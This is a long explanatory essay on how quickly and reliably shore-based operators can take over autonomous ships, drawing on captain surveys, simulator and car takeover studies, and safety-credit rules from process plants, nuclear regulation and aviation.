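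These answers are recollections, and Wróbel and colleagues say that such a small sample can hardly be representative. Only 37 of the 47 captains answered every question. The survey question included the captain's walk to the bridge, although one sentence in the paper's discussion could be taken to mean that the answers left it out. An operator already at a desk in a control room would not have to make that walk and could be faster. But a captain who reaches the bridge finds a colleague there who has been following events and can explain them. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains rated this handover as effective. Only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages, and 11 called them ineffective. The example ship has nobody on board to give a handover, so its operator would have to rely on alarms and screens.

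The survey cannot show which of these differences matters more. Simulator experiments are a better guide to that because they measure responses directly. But the survey does give reason to doubt that a minute is enough, and it provides a range of values to try in a calculation.

### Two encounters for the example ship

Both of these encounters are invented. They assume that the software asks for help as soon as it detects the other vessel, and that neither vessel changes course or speed in the meantime. When two vessels approach each other directly,

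available time = (distance at the request − distance at which the turn must begin) ÷ closing speed

Suppose another ship is coming straight towards the example ship at 18 knots. The example ship is moving at 12 knots, so the closing speed is 30 knots, or half a nautical mile a minute. The software detects the other ship at 6 nautical miles, and the turn must begin by the time the ships are 1.5 miles apart. That leaves 4.5 miles, which the two ships cover in nine minutes.

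In another case, a small boat is drifting ahead, and the sensors don't detect it until it is 1 nautical mile away. The example ship must begin its turn by the time the boat is 0.5 nautical miles away. The closing speed is only the ship's 12 knots, or 0.2 nautical miles a minute, so the operator has two and a half minutes. That is far less time than in the earlier case, even though the gap closes much more slowly, because the sensors detected the boat late.

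The table subtracts four possible response times from the available time. A negative number means that the operator is too late.

| Response time | Oncoming ship (9 minutes available) | Drifting boat (2.5 minutes available) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute, the upper end of Rødseth and Wennersberg's estimate | 8 minutes left | 1.5 minutes left |
| 2.9 minutes, the captains' average for emergencies | 6.1 minutes left | −0.4 minutes |
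| 5 minutes, the answer of nine captains | 4 minutes left | −2.5 minutes |
| 10 minutes, the slowest captains | −1 minute | −7.5 minutes |

Most of the captains would have had time to deal with the oncoming ship, but the slowest would have been a minute late. The collision regulations require both ships to turn away when they meet head-on, so the other ship might also turn. The owner should not count on this, because a control system generally cannot predict what the person steering another ship will do, as Rødseth and colleagues point out.

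Whether the operator of the drifting boat has time to act depends on whose estimate of the response time the assessor accepts. An operator who responds in one minute acts with time to spare, but at the captains' average the order comes 24 seconds too late. The owner could settle this by testing operators in the actual control room with the actual alarms. Until then, a regulator would be wise to treat the drifting boat as an emergency that the software has to handle alone.

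An automatic fallback can shorten the operator's time further. If the ship's fallback were a full stop that needed 0.7 nautical miles, the software would have to begin it at that distance from the boat. The operator would have a minute and a half to act before the stop began.

A designer can also run the calculation backwards to find how far away the ship must be when it asks for help:

distance at the request = distance at which the turn must begin + closing speed × (response time + margin)

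With a response time of ten minutes and a margin of two minutes, the request has to come when the oncoming ship is 7.5 nautical miles away, or when the drifting boat is 2.9 miles away. If the sensors cannot pick out a small boat at 2.9 miles, training the operator is unlikely to shorten the response time enough. The owner would have to slow the ship down, fit better sensors or stop counting on the operator for this kind of encounter.

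### Common mistakes in the comparison

The survey's averages do not show whether captains had enough time in every call. In the most stressful calls, captains had an average of 8.1 minutes and took an average of 3.1, leaving an average of five minutes to spare. If half of those calls had allowed 14 minutes and the other half 2.2, the average would still be 8.1, but a captain who always took 3.1 minutes would have been late for half of them. An assessor needs the shortest available times and the longest response times, and has to compare them for each encounter.

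Averages for the radio link have the same weakness. On one of the 5G networks that Denizer and colleagues measured, the median round trip took 38 milliseconds in port and 41 under way, but the slowest 1% took at least 118 milliseconds in port and 1,376 under way. A link test in port would have missed the longer delay. That delay is trivial next to a response of three minutes, but it could matter to an operator who is steering the ship by hand towards a quay.

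A more serious mistake is to assume that the system will detect when it needs help. Under the IMO code, an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is operating within the conditions it was designed for. This check can detect thick fog or a failed radar, but it is less likely to detect a software error in clear weather with all equipment working. If the example ship's software misclassifies the drifting boat as a patch of waves, it sends no request for help, and an operator watching another ship has no reason to look back. Rødseth and Wennersberg therefore require early detection by the automation if the operator is to do other things.

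A request for help can also come late. If the software spends four minutes looking for its own way past the oncoming ship, the operator has five minutes instead of nine. People make this mistake too. The captains in the survey most often named collision avoidance as their most stressful call, although they had probably dealt with such situations many times. Wróbel and colleagues suspect this was because junior officers had called them too late. A designer who asks experienced seafarers what should trigger an alarm could also get an incomplete list. No captain in the survey mentioned fire when asked for the usual reasons for a call, and it came up only when they were asked about the most stressful one.

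If the link is lost, the operator cannot act at all. Average delays leave out these cases, because a message that never arrives has no delay to measure. In Bokern and colleagues' harbour trials, the LTE connection worked with one control station attached but failed when they added a second, so they have no delay to report for that run. They found that the extra load made the network less reliable. Their test system also did not yet give urgent messages priority, which the IMO code recommends. Wherever the link might fail, the assessor should treat T_MR as infinite, the value that Rødseth and colleagues use when there is no human control. The ship then has to reach a fallback state unaided.

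Finally, the operator may be busy when the request arrives. Suppose that each of the other two ships needs the operator's full attention 5% of the time, and that these periods are independent. At least one of them then occupies the operator 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, of the time, so about one request in ten from the example ship has to wait. A four-minute wait would leave five minutes for the oncoming ship and none for the drifting boat. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a fog bank or a satellite fault could make all three ships need attention at once. In that case, the longest response time for any one ship should include the time the operator needs to deal with the other two, unless a colleague is free to help.

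The IMO code recommends that a control station showing alerts from several ships be able to pass a ship's alerts to another station, which helps only if someone is at that other station. The code also suggests that regulators may need to review the assumptions behind an approval if a control room approved for one ship takes on a second. Similarly, if the owner of the example ship gives its operator a fourth ship to watch, T_MR may rise for the three ships the operator already watches, even though nothing on board them has changed.

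## Testing what operators can do after long periods of watching

An operator who has watched three quiet voyages for two hours may respond to an alarm more slowly than at the start of the shift, or respond promptly but choose the wrong manoeuvre. A designer can calculate how much time the example ship's software gives the operator to act, but finding out what the operator does in that time requires tests on people. Researchers have run few such tests for ships, and most used small groups, simulators and watches much shorter than a working shift. An assessor therefore needs to know what each test measured.

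### What can go wrong during a watch

Attention falls when little happens on the screen. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited earlier research in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when there was hardly anything to see.

An operator can also be awake but check too little because the machine is usually right. In bridge-simulator exercises, instructors made the ship's satellite position drift by 300 metres every two minutes. Cadets and moderately experienced navigators took eight minutes on average to notice, by which time the error had reached 1.2 kilometres. Senior navigators noticed almost at once. Laying the radar picture over the chart would have shown that the position didn't match the coastline, but the slower groups tended to trust the position on the screen. They had been on watch for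 only a few minutes, so boredom is an unlikely explanation.

Operators can lose situation awareness without being careless. An operator who rightly gives full attention to one ship does not see what happens around another. Müller-Plath, in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, cites research that linked 71% of the human errors in maritime accident reports to problems with situation awareness, most often a failure to perceive something. Operators ashore also have less to perceive. In Man and Persson's *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (2026), ships' engineers described noticing developing faults by an odd sound or smell before any alarm went off.

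Skill fades more slowly than attention, so a rested, attentive operator can still handle a ship badly. Porathe asks how long an experienced deck officer working ashore would take to forget how a big ship moves in heavy seas. Some navigators in Man and Persson's study expected such a loss as interventions became rarer, but they had no measurements to support this.

An operator watching several ships may also mix them up, which researchers call the carryover effect. The operator of the example ship might order a turn to starboard because the ship they were handling a minute earlier had open water on that side. Man and Persson's interviewees consistently named this as a hidden risk, but how often it happens is unknown.

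These problems need different remedies, because a louder alarm may rouse an inattentive operator but will not help one who has forgotten how to handle the ship.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge combined several of these problems into an argument that a better machine leaves the person with a harder job. Applied to the example ship, it runs as follows:

1. The designer automates the encounters that software can handle and leaves the rest to the operator.
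2. As the software improves, the operator takes control less often.
3. People lose skills that they do not use, so the operator becomes less practised.
4. The operator takes control only when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary steering.
5. Better software therefore leaves rarer and harder cases to a less practised person.

She added that if designers install a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, the person cannot properly check its decisions as it makes them.

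Porathe illustrates the argument with the loss of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the automation disconnected, and a relatively inexperienced pilot suddenly had to fly by hand. All 228 people on board died. Critics blamed a loss of basic flying skills among airline pilots. But the crew also struggled to make sense of what the displays showed, so it is not possible to tell from this accident how much was due to faded skill and how much to lost situation awareness.

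The argument is weaker for some failures, because a task that software fails at may be easy for a person. If the example ship's cameras mistake a drifting boat for a patch of waves, an operator who happens to look might recognise it immediately, even if their ship handling is rusty. Employers can also provide practice, and Bainbridge herself suggested that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training.

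Better software can reduce accidents even if operators become worse at handling its failures. Suppose the software fails 100 times and operators prevent an accident in 90 of those cases, leaving ten accidents. If better software fails only ten times over the same period and operators prevent an accident in half of those cases, there are five accidents.

### Experiments with ship operators

In a 2024 Norwegian simulator experiment, seven deck officers supervised an autonomous 80-metre container ship and had to intervene when necessary, but only then. Each officer faced the same eight encounters, making 56 runs in total. The encounters were based on real traffic around a ferry crossing in Storfjorden, where the fjord is three to four nautical miles wide. When the software detected a possible conflict, the officer came onto the bridge and saw the software's proposed route on a chart. The manoeuvre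 began one to two minutes later unless the officer took over.

Experts had assessed each encounter independently. Half of the encounters needed an intervention, and the researchers scored the officers on two measures:

sensitivity = interventions made in time ÷ encounters that needed one

specificity = encounters rightly left alone ÷ encounters that needed no intervention

Sensitivity and specificity are both necessary because an officer who always takes over scores 100% on sensitivity without exercising any judgement. One officer intervened in seven of the eight encounters, catching all four faulty manoeuvres but also overriding three of the four sound ones, a specificity of 25%. Another intervened only twice and so missed at least two faulty manoeuvres.

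The officers did well in simple encounters and worse in complicated ones. In one crossing, a ferry gave way to a cruise ship although the rules entitled the ferry to hold its course, and five of the seven officers took control unnecessarily. Two of those interventions brought the ship dangerously close to another vessel. In interviews afterwards, the officers did not know this and thought they had understood the situation. Across the experiment, officers who said they understood the software's reasoning were no more accurate than those who did not. An owner therefore cannot treat operators' confidence as evidence that they can supervise the ship.

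The officers came fresh to each encounter, so this experiment tested their judgement at short notice but not after a long watch. The software was also wrong far more often than any regulator would accept, which may have made the officers suspicious of it.

A larger experiment at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology did vary the length of the watch. Its 32 participants were 16 licensed navigators and 16 people who regularly played video games. They supervised simulated copies of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that crosses a canal in Trondheim. In the test encounter, the ferry stopped to let one boat pass, which left it in the path of a second boat. If the participant did nothing, the second boat hit the ferry. Two 2024 papers analysed the results: *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues)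 and *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues).

| What the researchers varied | Conditions | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the collision | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 seconds; the largest effect |
| Workload | One ferry in light traffic, or three in heavier traffic | Worse with three ferries |
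| Warning or decision support | Present or absent | Worse without it |
| Watching beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | More boredom after 30 minutes, but little effect on performance |
| Background | Navigators or video-game players | Neither group did better overall |

Ten sessions ended in a collision before the participant took control, and three ended in a collision afterwards. Using a statistical model of these data, Cheng and colleagues estimated a 31% chance that a participant supervising three ferries would fail to take over before the collision. The researchers also increased the traffic from fewer than ten boats to fifteen when they added ferries, so the result does not show how much of the difficulty came from the extra ferries.

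The weak effect of a longer watch is surprising, given what Bainbridge wrote about half an hour of monitoring. But 30 minutes is a small part of a shift, and a moderate effect could go undetected in a group of 32. Cheng and colleagues did find that boredom mattered in combination with the available time. However, they told participants to keep monitoring the screens and made sure that they could see and hear the request to take over. The test therefore did not cover operators who look away or miss the alarm, which is what one would most fear after a long watch.

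The result for experience may also depend on the task. Steering a small, slow ferry away from two boats with a joystick may draw on skills that people learn well from video games. In the exercises with the drifting satellite position, however, senior navigators were far quicker than cadets. Experience may matter more for noticing wrong information than for steering once the danger is obvious.

The times do not apply to the example ship. At 5 knots, the second boat covered about 50 metres in 20 seconds, but the example ship has to begin its turn half a nautical mile from a drifting boat. The order of the effects is more likely to apply, because a container ship's operator also has to find the right ship, understand the traffic and act before a deadline.

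Some newer studies have gathered opinions about the operator's tools. For *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five people overrode a real autonomous vessel during a sea trial while imagining they were responsible for ten ferries. Interviewers asked them about situation awareness, workload and trust. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) collected feedback from four experienced mariners on explanations of a ship's planned manoeuvres, in a simulation where the software had every other vessel's exact position. Such studies can help designers improve a display, but an assessor cannot derive a failure rate from them. The simulation also left out the detection errors that an operator might have to catch.

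### What working control rooms add

Man and Persson, of the engineering company ABB, visited Nordic ferries and remote operations centres and drew on 44 professionals, 27 with a background in navigation and 17 in engineering or other technical work. They did not measure response times, but the conditions they saw and heard about differ from those in a simulator in ways that probably make the operator's job harder.

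One centre had up to 13 screens at each workstation, showing systems that worked in different ways. On one hybrid ferry, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mainly because of faulty battery sensors. Engineers on another described blackouts that set off hundreds of alarms at once. The researchers also saw a centre lose its connection to a ship during their visit. Participants in the Trondheim simulator, by contrast, faced one hazard at a time.

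False alarms give operators a reason to respond less urgently, but an alarm that clears on its own is not always false. Porathe (2023) recounts in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* that the generators on Viking Sky registered 18 low-oil alarms between five and nine on the morning of its blackout. The engine control room acknowledged them, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon the generators shut down. A test that uses only genuine, lasting alarms would not show how operators respond to a warning that has repeatedly cleared on its own.

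Staffing in practice is also more complicated than a fixed number of ships per person. At one centre, a backup operator watches the rest of the fleet when a critical event occupies a colleague, but participants doubted that this would work with a larger fleet. Another operator imagined two navigators and an engineer supervising four to six ships together. An experiment with one person and three ferries cannot show whether such a team would do better, because colleagues can share the work but also have to explain the situation to each other.

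### The larger body of evidence from cars

Researchers have studied takeovers in cars for much longer than in ships. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject and found that researchers disagree about when a takeover ends. Some stop timing when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or moving the brake pedal by more than 10%.

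The choice of measure matters because some studies found that drivers get their hands ready in about the same time whatever the situation. A test that records only the first touch of the controls can make a hard takeover look as easy as a simple one. Even the first deliberate input is only the start of regaining control, since a driver may brake two seconds after the takeover request without having seen the car behind.

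The review covers an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases from the literature. The average takeover took 2.72 seconds, but study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues warn that simulators and real cars can give substantially different results. Heavier traffic slows takeovers. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

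Averages also don't show that a minority of drivers take much longer to respond than the rest. In a simulator test with 60 people, 90% of heavily distracted drivers had their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals within six to seven seconds, and the other 10% took longer. In a test described in DEKRA's *great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, four participants did not try to take control at all. People like this have no response time to include in an average, so readers won't know about them unless the researchers report them separately.

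Drivers also need time after they take over. Liang and colleagues compared the warning times recommended in various studies with drivers' response times. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to respond and the recommended warning left another 6 seconds, so most of the time went on regaining stable control and completing the manoeuvre. The commonly used seven-second warning may be too short, since drivers who received it in one experiment had poor situation awareness. This weakens Rødseth and Wennersberg's estimate for operators ashore, which also started from seven seconds.

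A longer warning helps only up to a point. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm, and they tend to use some of the extra time. In one experiment, they responded in 2.07 seconds when they had three seconds and in 3.47 seconds when they had eleven. The captains surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues, in contrast, reported almost the same response times whether they had more time or less. A response time measured under one deadline may not hold under another, so a test for the example ship should use the deadlines that operators would face.

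The number of seconds drivers need is of little use for ships. A driver feels the car move, has only one vehicle to think about, and can often reasonably brake before fully understanding the danger. The operator of the example ship has to work out which ship is calling and what the other vessels intend, and the ship then needs a long distance to stop or turn. The broader findings are more useful: people touch the controls before they understand the situation, complicated traffic slows them down, and the slowest take far longer than the average.

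### Remedies and the evidence for them

Some evidence supports clearer displays. In *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Van de Merwe tested 34 navigators with displays that showed a collision-avoidance system's reasoning. The displays affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. The workload result is mildly encouraging, because the extra information could have made the job more tiring. But the displays did not reduce workload either, so an owner cannot use them as grounds for giving each operator more ships.

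The best display may depend on the situation. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, tested the position of takeover warnings in cars with 29 people and the timing of the warnings with 37. They suggest longer warnings in the driver's line of sight for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and shorter ones on a lower screen for hazards in simple surroundings. A ship display that works in open water would likewise need a separate test in a crowded harbour approach.

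Better alarms can save a little time. In an experiment included in Liang and colleagues' review, drivers who were talking on the phone took an average of 2.56 seconds to respond to a visual warning alone. Adding a sound reduced this to 2.11 seconds, and adding vibration as well brought no further gain (2.22 seconds). The saving of about half a second was less than half the typical spread between drivers, and it would make no practical difference to an operator who needs three minutes to understand the traffic.

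Porathe has proposed an alarm screen intended to shorten that longer part of the response. When the example ship detected a possible collision, the screen would show the other vessel's position and heading, the weather, the software's interpretation of the collision rules and its planned manoeuvre. A countdown would show when the manoeuvre would begin, and the operator could click to choose an alternative. The software would always have a plan and would never just hand over the ship. Porathe designed the screen for decisions one to ten minutes ahead and would not ask operators to make split-second ones.

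These are sensible principles, but Porathe developed the screen without testing it on users. Porathe also acknowledges the screen's main weakness, which is that it will show the wrong information if the software interprets the situation wrongly and will not appear if the software detects nothing.

Warnings in stages could give operators more time. *Three-Stage Predictive Warning System for Human Takeover in Automated Inland Vessels* (Hornig, Moser and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to river traffic. The Trondheim experiment supports giving a warning over giving none, but it did not compare one stage with three. Earlier stages will also produce more false alarms, because the software has to predict further ahead.

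The ship experiments support giving each operator fewer ships more directly than they support any other remedy, although the traffic in those experiments also changed. Porathe suggests varying the number over a shift, with up to six ships on the open ocean, fewer in busy waters and probably one during mooring. Each period would have a readiness level indicating to the software how quickly the operator can respond. Mixing port approaches with ocean passages might also relieve boredom, but this has not yet been tested.

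There is little evidence on the effect of practice. The Storfjorden experiment did not rule out that officers would have done better with more experience of the system. Porathe doubts that operators who have long lost their ship-handling skills could steer entirely by hand, and suggests letting them order a heading and speed or drag the route on a chart. Operators would then have less skill to maintain, but they would still have to judge which heading is safe.

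### Designing a test for the example ship

Suppose the owner claims that operators will bring the example ship under effective control within five minutes of a request. A convincing test would run through full shifts, including nights, with three ships to watch and the usual radio calls and paperwork. The owner could use a realistic simulator of the control room so that failures endanger nobody. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends judging operators on what they can demonstrably do, not just on the courses they have completed, and testing them with degraded sensors, delayed communications, several vessels and emergency handovers.

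The failures should come without notice, after quiet periods of different lengths, and some should come without an alarm. The effect of surprise is uncertain. On a test track, 27 professional truck drivers responded about equally fast whether or not the researchers had led them to expect a warning. But those drivers faced several urgent takeovers in one session, and operators who go weeks without one may behave differently.

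Rare failures make the test slow. One post needs about five operators to cover the week. If each faces one failure a week, the owner collects 30 results in six weeks. Even if all 30 are successes, the operators' true failure rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 successes in a row, or more than a year of testing. Several control rooms with the same equipment and staffing could pool their results. More frequent failures would also shorten the test, but operators would soon learn to expect them.

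Timing should continue until the ship is on a course that will pass the other vessel at a safe distance, not stop when the operator acknowledges an alarm or first turns the controls. The report should give the slowest times as well as the average, and count anyone who never responds as a failure. Careless data handling can hide these failures. In one of Gomaa and colleagues' experiments, the software logged a missed takeover as a reaction time of −2, so averaging the raw figures with those entries included would make the group look faster. Publishing individual results, as Veitch (2023) did with the raw data from the Trondheim experiment, lets others check for such mistakes.

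Independent experts should decide beforehand which encounters need an intervention. The Storfjorden method excludes any encounter on which the experts disagree, so every scored encounter has an agreed answer, but this may remove the most difficult cases. The owner could instead keep the disputed encounters and judge them by how closely the vessels pass.

Needless interventions have to count too, because they will far outnumber the necessary ones if the software is usually right. Suppose it proposes 1,010 manoeuvres, of which ten are wrong. An operator who performed like the officer with 25% specificity would correct all ten and override 750 of the 1,000 sound ones. Some of those overrides would do no harm. Several officers in Storfjorden took over only because they wanted to turn sooner, and a button to start the manoeuvre at once would have satisfied them. Other overrides would create new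 dangers. The owner should therefore set a limit on needless interventions before the test begins, since operators who know that only missed failures count against them have an incentive to take over every time.

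## Deciding how far safety may depend on the operator

Safety credit is the reduction in risk that an assessment allows for a person's expected intervention. Suppose tests show that operators bring the example ship under control in nine out of ten emergencies in which they have time to act, and the owner wants to use that result in the safety case, the documented argument that the ship is safe enough to sail. The result does not justify dividing the ship's accident rate by ten, because it leaves out the emergencies in which nobody has time to act and because an operator who can take control can also cause accidents. Industries that have relied on control-room staff for decades limit the credit they give, and nuclear regulators normally give none for the first half hour.

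### When an operator becomes a safety guarantor

An operator can make a ship safer without the safety case depending on them. To check whether it does, an assessor can calculate the ship's accident risk without the operator. If the ship still meets the regulator's limit on accidents, the operator adds safety beyond what the limit requires. Otherwise, the operator is a safety guarantor, someone the safety case relies on to intervene and prevent an accident when the machine fails.

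A guarantor would have to meet five conditions.

| Condition | What the owner has to show | How the example ship might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Independent detection | The operator can discover a danger that the software has missed | The only alarm comes from the software |
| Enough time | The slowest likely response fits into the shortest available time | The sensors pick up a drifting boat too late |
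| Authority | The operator may override the software and stop the ship without asking anyone | Company rules require a call to a manager first |
| Working controls | Orders reach the ship, and the ship obeys them, during the failure in question | The fault that disables the software also cuts the radio link |
| Measured success rate | Operators succeed often enough in realistic tests, including at night | The only results come from short simulator sessions |

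Doing well on one condition cannot make up for failing another, since a quick and skilful operator is no help if the link is down. Independent detection is probably the hardest condition to meet. The owner could install a second collision alarm ashore, but if it uses the same camera as the first, both may miss the same boat. An alarm that uses coastal radar would be more independent.

How far safety may depend on the operator can differ from one hazard to the next. The owner may be able to rely on the example ship's operator to stop it drifting ashore after an engine failure, but not to avoid a fishing boat that turns suddenly, so the owner should claim credit for the operator separately for each hazard.

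### The tenfold threshold in process plants

In a chemical plant, an alarm might warn that a tank is about to overflow, and an operator then closes a valve. Engineers describe the reliability of such an arrangement by its probability of failure on demand, the share of occasions on which it fails when the plant needs it:

risk reduction factor = 1 ÷ probability of failure on demand

An arrangement that fails one time in ten reduces the risk by a factor of ten. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive wrote for its inspectors at major hazard sites, classes an alarm and the operator's response as a "low integrity" safety function if the risk reduction claimed for them is no more than tenfold. Above that, they count as a safety instrumented system, and the much more demanding standard BS EN 61511 applies. An owner can therefore claim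 more than the usual cap of ten, but only by showing that the sensor, the alarm, the person and the valve together meet that standard.

HSE expects owners to treat even alarms in the lower band as "highly managed alarms", which have more requirements than ordinary alarms in areas such as documentation, training, maintenance and testing.

The operator's errors alone can use up the whole allowance. According to HSE's *Control systems*, assessors typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. If the sensor and valve between them fail one time in 50, the arrangement works on 0.98 × 0.9, or about 88%, of occasions, and the risk falls by a factor of only 8.5. On the example ship, failures of the radio link and steering gear would reduce the factor in the same way.

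A tenfold reduction is, if anything, generous for collisions at sea, because the ship's operator has to judge what other vessels will do, while the plant operator often has one prescribed action to take. Even 30 successful tests in a row would barely support a reduction that large.

### Error estimates that depend on time

Human reliability analysis is the practice of estimating how likely people are to fail at a task and what makes failure more likely. Some of its methods give a failure probability that falls as the available time grows, because more people will have worked out what is wrong. A simple version has two parts:

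P(failure) = P(too slow) + P(in time) × P(wrong action)

Suppose 60% of the example ship's operators need more than two and a half minutes to respond, 2% need more than nine, and 8% of those who respond in time choose the wrong action. With nine minutes available, the probability of failure is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08, or about 10%. With two and a half minutes, it is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.08, or about 63%. An owner who measured the 10% failure rate in slow encounters and applied it to fast ones would underestimate the probability of failure by a factor of about six.

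In this version, extra time never brings the figure below 8%, because some people will still choose wrongly. That limit may be too high, since an operator with time to spare can notice a mistake and correct it. It may also be too low if a wrong first diagnosis makes the operator ignore later evidence.

*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that the time available should come from engineering models of the fault, and the time required from task analysis, simulation or observation. The estimates remain rough. HSE's guidance does not cover how to choose an operator's reliability figure, and it warns that techniques such as HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, need expert application and are open to user error. A regulator should read a failure probability of 0.0984 for the example ship's operator as about one in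 ten, if the inputs are right.

### Thirty minutes without the operator

Because people's responses are uncertain, nuclear regulators ask designers not to rely on them at the start of a fault. Under ONR's principles, safety systems should start automatically for fast-acting faults, and no human action should be necessary for about 30 minutes. ONR explains that power reactors are complex, can fail in many ways and may be hard to diagnose, so staff need time to work out what has happened.

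The rule limits what a designer may count on, but operators may still act earlier. ONR wants operators to be able to start safety functions at any time but not to cancel a correct automatic action. The equivalent on the example ship would let the operator order an emergency stop at any time but not cancel one while a boat lay ahead. This is harder to arrange at sea, because the software may be wrong about the boat.

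ONR counts the 30 minutes from when the operator becomes aware of the problem, while the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) counts from the event that causes it. If a fault takes six minutes to set off an alarm, WENRA's rule leaves the operator 24 minutes after the alarm and ONR's leaves 30. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

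The 30-minute rule has exceptions. WENRA accepts earlier actions if the plant's operator justifies them, writes clear procedures and has staff practise regularly in a full simulator. ONR allows the owners of simpler facilities to argue that 30 minutes has little value for them. The rule applies to the deliberately cautious analysis of faults that a plant must be designed to withstand. In the separate analysis that estimates overall risk, ONR wants realistic timings, not an assumption that people do nothing for half an hour. ONR has since published a 2026 edition of its principles for consultation, so the wording may change.

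The reasoning behind the 30-minute figure also applies to ships, because their software has to keep them safe for longer than the operator needs to respond. But the figure is too long for collisions. The example ship travels six nautical miles in 30 minutes, and most close encounters are over long before that, so a regulator who copied the number would be giving the operator no credit for preventing collisions. For a slow fault, such as a gradual loss of cooling, 30 minutes might be practical.

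Where a design relies on operators, the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear rules also require an assessment of how those operators might make matters worse, by misusing equipment or misjudging how to recover. Owners of autonomous ships could easily forget this step.

### Flying with one pilot asleep

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, for about two to two and a half hours at a time. The sleeping pilot is trained and only a few metres from the controls, a better backup than many autonomous ships would have. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as keeping both pilots in the cockpit.

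*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) identifies three main obstacles, based on earlier research, interviews, a survey of pilots and two sets of simulator experiments.

Pilots can be impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking by grogginess, which researchers call sleep inertia. People judge their own recovery poorly, and most pilots in one set of experiments found it difficult to stay out of decisions for a fixed recovery period. An emergency may also leave them much less time to recover. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot typically has only 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask before becoming unable to act usefully.

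The pilot flying may also become ill or fall asleep. In the fatigue experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average, and up to four minutes, to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could detect incapacitation as well as a colleague does.

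Lastly, nobody checks the work of a pilot who is alone. One pilot in the experiments chose the wrong airport for an emergency landing, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.

Some of the evidence was favourable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. But the pilot who had been resting was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, and few crews took part.

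EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that the arrangement is as safe as flying with two pilots. This does not prove that it is less safe, and the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems they plan to use. EASA put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a safeguard, and it wants the benefits of new cockpit technology demonstrated in normal two-pilot flying first.

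The example ship has the same weakness in its control room. If its only operator falls ill, three ships lose their backup, and nobody may notice until one of them needs help much later. An owner who counts the operator as a safeguard needs a colleague or a device that will notice the illness within minutes. The owner could also follow EASA's order of proof by keeping a crew on board while the operator ashore works as if the ship had no crew.

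### How a rescue at sea can fail

The most detailed account of what can go wrong during a rescue on an autonomous ship comes from SAFEMASS, a study by the classification society DNV GL for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). The report, *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and colleagues, 2020), covers three highly automated ships with a small crew and a bridge that is sometimes empty: a passenger ship on a short domestic route, a short-sea cargo ship and an ocean-going cargo ship. Industry experts spent two days identifying hazards, which the researchers used to trace the causes of two accidents, a collision and a capsize.

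An officer away from the bridge has to get through five steps, and any of them can fail:

1. The system raises an alarm. It may raise none, or raise it too late, if the designers set the limits of normal operation wrongly.
2. The officer notices it. The portable alarm may have a flat battery, or the officer may be somewhere noisy.
3. The officer goes to the bridge. Someone who has often seen the automation cope may decide not to bother, and someone inside a tank may take too long to get out.
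4. The officer gains situation awareness, which a poor display can prevent.
5. The officer takes the right action, despite stress and rusty skills.

An officer can fail at the last step by trusting the automation too much and leaving it alone when it is wrong, or by distrusting it and overriding it when it is right.

High reliability at each step is not enough to make the whole rescue reliable. If the officer and equipment succeed at each of the five steps 98% of the time, independently of the other steps, the rescue succeeds about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). That is about the same as the one failure in ten that HSE describes as typical. The 98% is invented, because a two-day workshop can identify how a rescue might fail but cannot measure how often each failure occurs.

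Øie and colleagues also describe how the emergency may begin long before the alarm. A ship with many sensors can produce so many minor alarms that a small crew acknowledges them without investigating. The ship might then sail with a damaged cargo hatch, which matters only when a storm sends waves over the deck. They propose measures including reliable portable alarms and a way for officers to follow radio traffic when they are away from the bridge.

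For an operator ashore, switching from another ship's screen is a step similar to climbing out of a tank, and it can fail for similar reasons. The second part of EMSA's *SAFEMASS* study covers three similar types of ship without crews, which are closer to the example ship.

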